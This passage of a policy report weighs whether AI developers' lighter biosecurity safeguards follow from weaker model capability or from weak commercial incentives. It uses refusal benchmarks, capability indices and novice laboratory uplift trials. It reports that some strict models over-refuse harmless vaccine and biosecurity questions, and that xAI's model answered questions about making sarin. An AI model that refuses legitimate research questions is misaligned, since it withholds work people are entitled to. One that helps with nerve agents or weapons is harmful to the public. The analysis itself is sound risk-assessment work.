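NIST's draft also allows practice to vary with a developer's size and resources. This is a separate reason for lighter measures, and it is weaker on safety grounds because being made by a small company doesn't make a model less dangerous.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about what weaker models need. It was written by staff at Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It recommends the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models, and standardised evaluations for those level with the frontier. Models well below the frontier, it says, need only "lighter-touch measures", such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community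 and industry.

Z.ai has an interest in the answer, since it publishes open-weight models, and GLM 5.2 refused only a third of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. But Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because anyone can modify it and nobody can monitor its use.

Anterola and colleagues account for this in the formula by multiplying the AI-enabled harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, less than 1 if only vetted users have access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. In the invented example, a factor of 3 would raise the expected deaths from the weaker model's uplift from 100 to 300 a year. A weak open-weight model's openness therefore counts against the lighter treatment its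 weakness would justify, and the balance depends on how far behind the frontier it is.

Z.ai seems to have taken the point about openness seriously with GLM-5.3. Citing dual-use risks, it gave the model to vetted security partners first, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

A developer needs a fairly good evaluation to know that its model is far enough below the frontier for simplified evaluation. Tse and colleagues themselves say that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and models. A developer that tests lightly because it assumes its model is weak may never find out that it was wrong.

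### What strict safeguards cost

There is little reason to leave strong safeguards off a weak model unless they have a significant downside. The best evidence that they do is over-refusal, where models refuse harmless prompts. On BioTIER, where most models answered nearly all the harmless prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 answered only 76% and 79%, and Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's other strict models answered between 86% and 89%. Models that refused more of the dangerous prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The harmless questions that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were mainly close to dangerous topics, the kind that people working on vaccines or biosecurity are most likely to ask.

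But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter with little effect on its answers to harmless prompts. It refused 45.5% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts in May and 73.5% on 2 July, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two points. The increase in refusals seems to have come from a filter, because Google's outer software produced none of them in May and almost all of them in July. Between the same two rounds, refusals of dangerous prompts fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 points for Grok 4.20. Loosening the safeguards did not make these models noticeably more helpful on this test, since they answered almost the same share of harmless prompts as before.

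Other models also suggest that over-refusal increases little at first and much more at the highest refusal rates. OpenAI's o3-pro and the May version of Grok 4.20 refused 76% and 80% of the dangerous prompts and still answered more than 95% of the harmless ones. Large drops in answers to harmless prompts appear only among Anthropic's models that refuse more than 90% of dangerous ones. Over-refusal could therefore be a good reason for a developer to stop at 75% or 80%, but it is a poor reason for Mistral to stay at 10%, because Mistral could apparently refuse most dangerous prompts while its answer rate on harmless ones fell by no more than about five percentage points.

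BioTIER probably understates the drawbacks of safeguards, though. Its harmless prompts tend to be short questions about concepts, and safeguards may interfere more with practical work. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of these prompts, but in the RefusalBench tests it refused more than half of the benign protein-design requests. BioTIER also leaves out the cost of building a filter, running it on every message or storing conversations for monitoring, which may be harder for a small developer to afford than for Google.

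A filter like Google's doesn't help an open-weight developer, who can instead train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Trained refusals can be removed, but they need not cause much over-refusal either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused far more of the dangerous prompts than any of Mistral's models and still answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones.

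## The argument that weak incentives explain the difference

The rival explanation is that some developers use light safeguards because they have little to gain from stronger ones. The developer and its paying customers bear the cost, while nearly all the people protected are outsiders. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it unless laws, lawsuits or reputation give them a reason to.

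### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company's bioweapons classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. This reduces Anthropic's margins, and nothing requires any company to keep its classifiers. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by dropping its classifiers whatever the others do, even though everyone would be safer if they all kept them. He has an interest in this argument, since a rule requiring every developer to run classifiers would remove a cost disadvantage for Anthropic.

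The earlier invented example shows how far a developer's interests may differ from everyone else's. The weaker model added one successful attack per century, and safeguards that blocked 90% of attempts saved a net 30 lives a year. If society values each life at $10 million, those safeguards are worth $300 million a year. Suppose they cost the developer $20 million a year, and an attack involving its model would cost it $1 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The safeguards prevent 0.009 attacks a year, which saves the developer $9 million a year. The developer would therefore save money by leaving them off, even though their value to society is fifteen times what they cost.

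For the frontier model in the same example, the safeguards prevent 0.072 attacks a year. That is worth $72 million to the developer, so it would install the safeguards out of self-interest. A purely selfish company might therefore protect its strong models and neglect its weak ones, which is also what the capability explanation predicts.

Developers may spend too little even on safety that their customers want. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies will pay for a safer one. But the developer bargains with each agency over the fee and collects only part of what the extra safety is worth, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a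 whole. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis. Including them would probably widen the shortfall, because a travel agency loses no more than anyone else from a biological attack and has no reason to pay extra to prevent one.

Drug companies also compete hard, yet they rarely skimp on safety testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, heavy liability and patients who prefer proven medicines, whereas AI customers struggle to judge safety and may care more about features. Even well-informed AI customers might not do much to prevent misuse, because a bioweapon could harm anyone, whereas a bad drug harms the patient who takes it.

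Lawsuits could make developers pay for harm to outsiders, but only if someone can connect the harm to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes incentives to invest in safety as weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Tracing is especially difficult for open-weight models because the developer has no record of what people do with their own copies. Developers being unable to pay damages seems to be a smaller problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence of this among major AI developers and gives more weight to competition and to the fact that safety research is expensive and also benefits a company's rivals. A pandemic might be an exception because the damage could exceed everything a developer owns.

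This argument is mostly theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, noted that there were no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market to draw on, and that the case for concern relied on economic principles and evidence from other fields. It also pointed out that a company could lose its users' trust by releasing a risky model, and that in the long run this might be a stronger incentive than the pressure to release quickly.

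The theory also explains why protection is low better than why it differs between companies. Anthropic and Mistral both sell to customers who gain nothing from refusals, yet Anthropic's strictest models refuse far more dangerous requests than any of Mistral's. Something must push some developers harder than others, perhaps their leaders' convictions, corporate clients who fear a scandal, or exposure to particular courts and regulators. Amodei says Anthropic pays for classifiers because it feels this is the right thing to do, a motive that a rival may not share.

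Law is the most obvious way to make up for weak incentives. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei argues that such transparency is no longer enough. He wants mandatory testing by outside experts for several dangers, including biological weapons, and wants the government to have the power to block models that fail.

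### The missing measurements

A developer can call its light safeguards proportionate only if it has some idea of how dangerous its model is. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), part of a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks developers' safety practices, a developer can show that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. A developer with light safeguards has only the first option, which requires tests.

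The Future of Life Institute looked for such tests when it prepared its Summer 2026 index. It recorded what nine companies had disclosed about their flagship models by 3 June 2026. The table shows its findings for five of those companies.

| Model | Biology tests | Cyber tests | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Published | Published | Not specified |
| Z.ai's GLM-5 | No details | One benchmark score, not part of a risk assessment | None |
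| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

xAI is the exception among the five. It tested Grok 4.1 on correcting laboratory protocols and on genetic cloning, among other things, and found that its biology results were broadly similar to those of Grok 4. In cybersecurity it was well below human experts. But xAI did not assign the model a risk level, and the Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. So xAI measured its model's capability without explaining what followed from the result.

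Other companies have explained their decisions about safeguards. Meta found that Muse Spark, without safeguards, met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemistry and biology, and added protections before releasing it. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accurate information but not enough novel or complete detail at critical stages to reach the company's threshold. Google can at least cite that result to explain why Gemini refuses less than Claude. Mistral and DeepSeek have published nothing comparable.

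The Institute also looked for uplift trials with human volunteers, but none of the nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had reported one for its listed flagship. Anthropic had run trials with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had tested whether models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices with practical laboratory work. Mistral and DeepSeek therefore deserve particular criticism for lacking even basic published tests, but not for lacking a trial on their latest models.

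This gap already existed in 2025, when *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, counted ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had released any information about such tests. Epoch AI points out that developers have an incentive to test too little or under-report what they find, because a worrying result creates extra work. A company that would rather not pay for safeguards has the same reason to avoid tests that could show it needs them.

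Disclosure also varied among companies that admitted their models might be dangerous. By late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons and therefore needed safeguards. AI Lab Watch found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards in its report, not even that it used classifiers to block harmful answers. xAI said it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked, and its model answered direct questions about making sarin, a nerve agent.

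Weak capability can't excuse this silence, since all four companies had said their models might be dangerous. But a company that says little about its safeguards may still have them. AI Lab Watch acknowledged that xAI might have chosen filters that were narrow but effective.

### What the missing tests can and cannot prove

A developer that has never measured its model's dangerous capability can't have based its light safeguards on such a measurement. It might still have made a rough guess, for instance from the model's general benchmark scores, and the guess might be right. If the untested model is harmless, light safeguards are proportionate by luck. The missing tests are therefore stronger evidence of poor decision-making than of a dangerous model.

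Amodei conceded something similar about DeepSeek in a February 2025 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk. Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about bioweapons that was hard to find on Google or in textbooks. DeepSeek's model did worse than nearly every other model it had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". But Amodei did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might be later that year or the next. If he was right, DeepSeek's missing safeguards were doing little harm, as the capability explanation would suggest. His concession is easier to trust than his criticism because he runs a competitor and spent much of the interview arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

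The concession applied only for a limited time. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling an attacker's chance of success in several relevant areas. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro still refused under 30% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. Whether the excuse still applies to DeepSeek depends on how much its models have improved since Amodei made the remark.

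Developers may also have run tests that they did not publish. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information and a survey, and acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey. Z.ai did, and the Institute recorded that the released GLM-5 was the same version that had gone through Z.ai's final safety evaluations, which implies that Z.ai ran such evaluations.

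It is sensible to keep parts of a biology test secret, because the questions and answers could help an attacker. But a developer can report that its model did badly without revealing the questions. Epoch AI doubts that such secrecy accounts for everything developers leave out. A company trying to sell a model may also not want to advertise that the model is bad at biology.

Staffing is a better excuse for skipping some tests than others. A laboratory trial with human volunteers is expensive, and a small company may be unable to run one for every release. But a company with a weak model can make its case with an inexpensive test. Epoch AI considers a low score on biology benchmarks good evidence that a model adds little risk, but considers a high score ambiguous. One such benchmark, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, asks models to troubleshoot virology experiments, and a low score on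 it would do much to justify light safeguards. Staffing is a stronger excuse for a small company whose model scores well, since it would need the trial to find out what the score means. The excuse hardly applies to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies.

National rules also differ. China's binding rules cover such things as security assessments before release and the labelling of AI-generated content, but the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule there that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI or defines how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological weapons among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but requires evaluations only for cyberattacks. The Institute suggests that these differences may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety commitments.

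That is plausible, but it is a version of the incentive explanation, in which companies do little more than regulators demand. It also doesn't explain Mistral, which is based in the European Union, where a voluntary Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to run state-of-the-art evaluations for the most serious risks.

Mistral's leaders may not believe that frontier AI is dangerous. The Institute's reviewers found them more dismissive of frontier AI risk than the leaders of any other company in the index. If that view is sincere, Mistral might keep its safeguards light even if stronger ones cost nothing. But Mistral also has a financial reason to hold that view, because it would have to pay for stronger safeguards.

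### What each explanation predicts

Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing either small and large models from the same company or equally capable models from different companies. The second comparison is a cleaner test, because even a selfish developer may protect its large models more than its small ones if the large ones are more likely to cause a scandal.

Changes to a model's safeguards after release are useful evidence because the model itself usually stays the same. The reason for the change still matters, because the model's marginal uplift can fall if better models become available, and new tests can change the developer's estimate of the danger. If a company protects its strongest models heavily, the safeguards on its weak models show whether it relaxes when there is less to protect against.

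| Case | If capability explains safeguards | If incentives explain safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Small and large models from one company | Lighter safeguards on the small model | Similar safeguards, unless the large model carries more legal or reputational risk |
| Equally capable models from different companies | Similar safeguards | Different safeguards, depending on each company's costs and the pressure it faces |
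| A model whose safeguards change after release | The change follows new evidence of danger or a change in what else is available | The change follows complaints, bad publicity, competition or new laws |
| A weak model from a careful company | Light safeguards | Safeguards nearly as strong as on the company's best models |

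## How much dangerous capability models below the frontier have

A model can be well behind the frontier and still be dangerous. The case for lighter safeguards assumes that weaker models can't do much harm, so it depends on whether a model has passed the point where it becomes dangerous, as well as on how far it trails the frontier.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity in October 2026, about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In the same month, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. The model turned security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct.

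### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Epoch AI measures general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark works for this over several years, because old ones become too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models. The index combines many benchmarks instead. It gives each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, using whichever values best fit all the known scores:

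expected score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how fast scores rise above that point. This lets us compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The scale is arbitrary and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

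In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Four months may be an underestimate. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* points out that Epoch AI uses a generous definition of catching up. The group recalculates the index many times on random resamples of its data, and counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. By the central estimates alone, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, had reached a level that closed models passed five months earlier with Gemini 3 Pro. Companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than the gap to models on sale suggests.

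*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the result for long attacks weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

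| Estimate | Capability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

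Public benchmarks can make a model look better than it is, because their questions may end up in its training data. CAISI therefore wrote a software test that it keeps private. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, against 61% for Claude Opus 4.8, but both scored about 91% on a public set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Leaked questions might explain why the two models scored about the same on the public set, or those questions may have become too easy to separate strong models.

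### Whether the lag is the same in biology

A model's general lag behind the frontier may be a poor guide to its lag in biology. A developer that concentrates on programming can raise its models' general scores without teaching them more virology. Lags also vary by skill. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. That result is relevant to biology because someone struggling in a laboratory might well want help with photographs.

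The general index can understate or overstate a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b is 6.5 points behind o3 on the index, but was only 1.2 percentage points behind it on the test of practical biological know-how mentioned earlier, so the index understated its ability in biology. The index may overstate the biological ability of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. It is nearly 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the index, but the two look much closer on biological tasks.

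*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three such tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments to pass DNA-synthesis companies' checks, and programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Scores run from 0 to 1 and exclude attempts that the model refused.

| | Released | Fragment design | Evading checks | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
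| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.71 (refused at least half) | Refused over 90% | 0.93 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | February 2026 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Human experts, average | | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The two open-weight models, released eight or nine months after Claude Opus 4, were about level with it on fragment design and scored lower on the robot task. Kimi's lower robot score could be due to chance, since each model had only ten runs, but Qwen's probably isn't. These results suggest a lag in biological capability of at least eight months, longer than the general lag, although three tasks that all reward programming are weak evidence.

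Both open-weight models scored far above the human experts, but the comparison is a little unfair to the humans because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool for some of this work instead of writing code. The experts had doctorates or equivalent experience, at least two years of programming in Python, and up to five hours for each task. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task.

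SecureBio's dashboard could give a better estimate. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which applies Epoch AI's method to biology tests alone. When it announced the dashboard, SecureBio said that frontier models had passed human experts and were still improving, but it didn't say how far behind open-weight models were.

### Eighteen months after Claude Opus 4

Even without knowing exactly how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology, we can use release dates to judge whether they have probably reached a particular level. Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and eighteen months had passed by December 2026. If the best open-weight models take less than eighteen months to match a closed model, they are now at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic thought those safeguards necessary.

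| Assumed lag | When the best open-weight models match Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| 4 months | September 2025 |
| 7 months | December 2025 |
| 14 months | July 2026 |

The two longer figures come from Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average and fourteen at most, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Even a fourteen-month gap would have closed by the summer of 2026.

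Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4 on the index. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B Thinking, released two months later, scores 145.8, but that lead is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Kimi K2.6 has a clearer lead, at 151.6. Open-weight models caught up so quickly partly because Claude Opus 4 was not the most capable model overall even when it came out. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scores 147.3.

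Some small closed models have also reached this level. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, from March 2026, scores 146.2, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 143.1. An attacker may not need a data centre to run a model this capable. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within about a year.

However, a model that matches Claude Opus 4 is not necessarily dangerous. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company activated ASL-3 as a precaution, so the dangerous level of capability may be higher. Suppose it is the level that GPT-5.5 reached in April 2026. The best open-weight models would have reached it in August 2026 if they lag by four months, or in November if they lag by seven. If they lag by fourteen months, they would not reach it until June 2027.

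The same uncertainty affects cyber misuse. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. At the usual lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched those two between August and November, but AISI warns that the lag may not hold for jumps of that size.

The calculation also covers only the best open-weight models. In the table Epoch AI published with its comparison of Chinese and American models, Claude Opus 4 scores 143.1, while Mistral Medium 3 scores 134.9 and DeepSeek-V3.1 138.5. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest refusal rate in BioTIER, and its developer could argue from these scores that it was weaker than any model Anthropic had protected with ASL-3. The developer would soon have lost that argument, because DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 144.6 in the same table.

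### The Virology Capabilities Test

Comparing models with human experts avoids having to choose a reference model. The best-known such test in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which its developer, SecureBio, describes as 322 questions about practical virology, with an emphasis on working out why an experiment has gone wrong. Some questions include photographs or microscope images. They cover methods that could be misused, such as isolating viruses and altering their genes, but leave out openly hazardous material.

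SecureBio wanted questions that can't easily be answered by searching the internet. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which scientists usually pick up by working in a laboratory. Most questions list several statements and ask for every correct one, and a partial answer gets no credit. Epoch AI reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities.

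According to METR (2026), o3 outscored 94% of the virologists tested on questions in their own specialities. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later became the first model to outscore every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.5 was the second, with 52.0%. SecureBio tested it before release, with the developer's biology filter turned off.

GPT-5.5 still got nearly half the questions wrong, so the test is far from too easy. But o3's result is more relevant to the models with light safeguards, because o3 is now well below the frontier and several open-weight models have passed it on Epoch AI's general index. If their skill in virology has kept pace with their general ability, some freely downloadable models can now answer these questions better than most specialists.

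The strictest models are harder to rank because their refusals hide how capable they are. On a similar SecureBio test about especially worrying human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and scored higher on the rest. It might be more capable, or the questions it answered might have been easier. Open-weight models rarely refused in ABC-Bench, so comparing them with a strict closed model on tests like these can easily be misleading.

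A high score shows that a model can answer well when an expert writes the question. An amateur may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. Measuring how much amateurs gain requires an experiment with people.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest experiment of this kind took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding the trial with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Researchers mostly from Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

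The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, gave them four hours of training in how to use AI models, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

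The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Three of these were core steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. For safety, the study used a virus that can't replicate by itself. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

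The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured marginal uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, but a difference of one person could easily be chance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
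|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of those without it, and this difference was significant. But Hong and colleagues compared the groups in several ways, which made it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by chance.

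The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps came in sequence, so a group that gets more people past the first step of a task will tend to be ahead at the later steps too.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it may have had no effect, and it probably did not triple anyone's chances. Amodei claimed that mid-2025 models might be doubling or tripling an attacker's chance of success in several areas, but only the lower end of that claim, a doubling, falls within this range.

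The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only about 6% of participants did. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

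### Why good test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory

The models made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Newer models also make errors that take expertise to spot. In SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5, the model misread a scientific paper and defended its mistake until an expert pointed it out.

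Some of what the novices needed was also easier to show than to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. People who used the models heavily were no more successful at growing cells than people who used them lightly, so more practice with the models may not have helped.

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The largest gain was on an ABC-Bench task in designing DNA fragments, where the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. In the Cambridge laboratory, by contrast, AI made no visible difference to how many novices managed to assemble DNA. The fragments there already existed, so the novices had to choose the right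 ones and then do the practical work.

Models also do less well on realistic laboratory problems than on question-and-answer tests. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had adapted a published protocol for a real experiment, and asked nine models to do the same. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Adapting a protocol is routine for a working biologist, but even the best of these models is not yet reliable enough at it to guide someone who can't check its advice.

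Robots could remove some of the need for practical skill. Liu and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, write instructions for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. A person told the model where the materials were and passed on any error messages. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. This was a simple job with a commercial kit, but it shows that a model now well below the frontier can direct practical work when a robot does the pipetting.

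### Other trials

Planning trials have found more uplift than laboratory trials. Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to the plans written with Claude 4 models, and found fewer mistakes in them that would have caused the plans to fail. A 2023 experiment had found no significant difference between plans written with AI and those written with only the internet. Anthropic attributes the change to how much models had improved in between.

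Biologists with doctorates also seem to do better on written tasks with AI. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.5, those using the model scored about twice as high on a virus-reconstruction task as similar biologists who had only the internet. Claude Opus 4.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which came out about four months later, both score 149.9 on Epoch AI's general index. If GLM-5.1 is equally good at biology, an expert could now get similar help from a freely available model. But the novice trials show that much of the gain on written tasks can be lost in the laboratory.

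The other laboratory trials were too small to change the overall conclusion. Anthropic ran one with eight people in 2024 and found no uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten colleagues with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a particular small protein, and found no significant uplift either.

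### What the trial implies for today's weaker models

The Cambridge trial is about as close as anyone has come to measuring how much a good open-weight model could help a novice. The participants' models had no classifiers, much like an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. The strongest was GPT-5, which became available partway through the trial and scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. The open-weight models GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, both from April 2026, score about the same. If they are also about as good at biology, a novice using one of them would probably have done about as well as the participants did. The newer GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 may help more.

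On this evidence, a developer whose model is no better than the ones in the trial can reasonably argue that the model adds only modestly to what a novice could do with the internet. The argument is weaker for experts, who can spot a model's mistakes and already have the practical skills the novices lacked. Nobody has run a comparable laboratory trial with experts.

The trial may also have underestimated how much AI would help a real novice attacker. Participants could use AI only during the sessions and couldn't study at home, whereas a determined attacker might work for much longer and learn to use the models better. But the trial may have overestimated the danger in other ways, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also chose a virus easier to make than influenza. In METR's account,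 one of the trial's senior authors concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

It is also unclear how much uplift in a trial raises the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. These are expert guesses about a trial that has not happened. The mid-2025 models probably fell well short of a fivefold increase, since the top of Hong and colleagues' range was 2.6.

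The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests for each release. METR says this approach works only if a developer can strengthen its safeguards after a bad result, which rules out open-weight models.

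## How much of the difference in safeguards capability accounts for

BioTIER's refusal rates show that companies mostly protect their stronger models more than their weaker ones, as the capability explanation predicts. But there are also large gaps in refusal rates between companies whose models are about equally capable, and the explanation doesn't account for those.

### Models from the same company

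Comparing models from one company keeps its leaders, customers and legal exposure roughly constant. The clearest comparison is between Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released together in May 2025. When Marshall and colleagues tested both on 7 April 2026, Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts and Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. The researchers attribute the difference to Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards.

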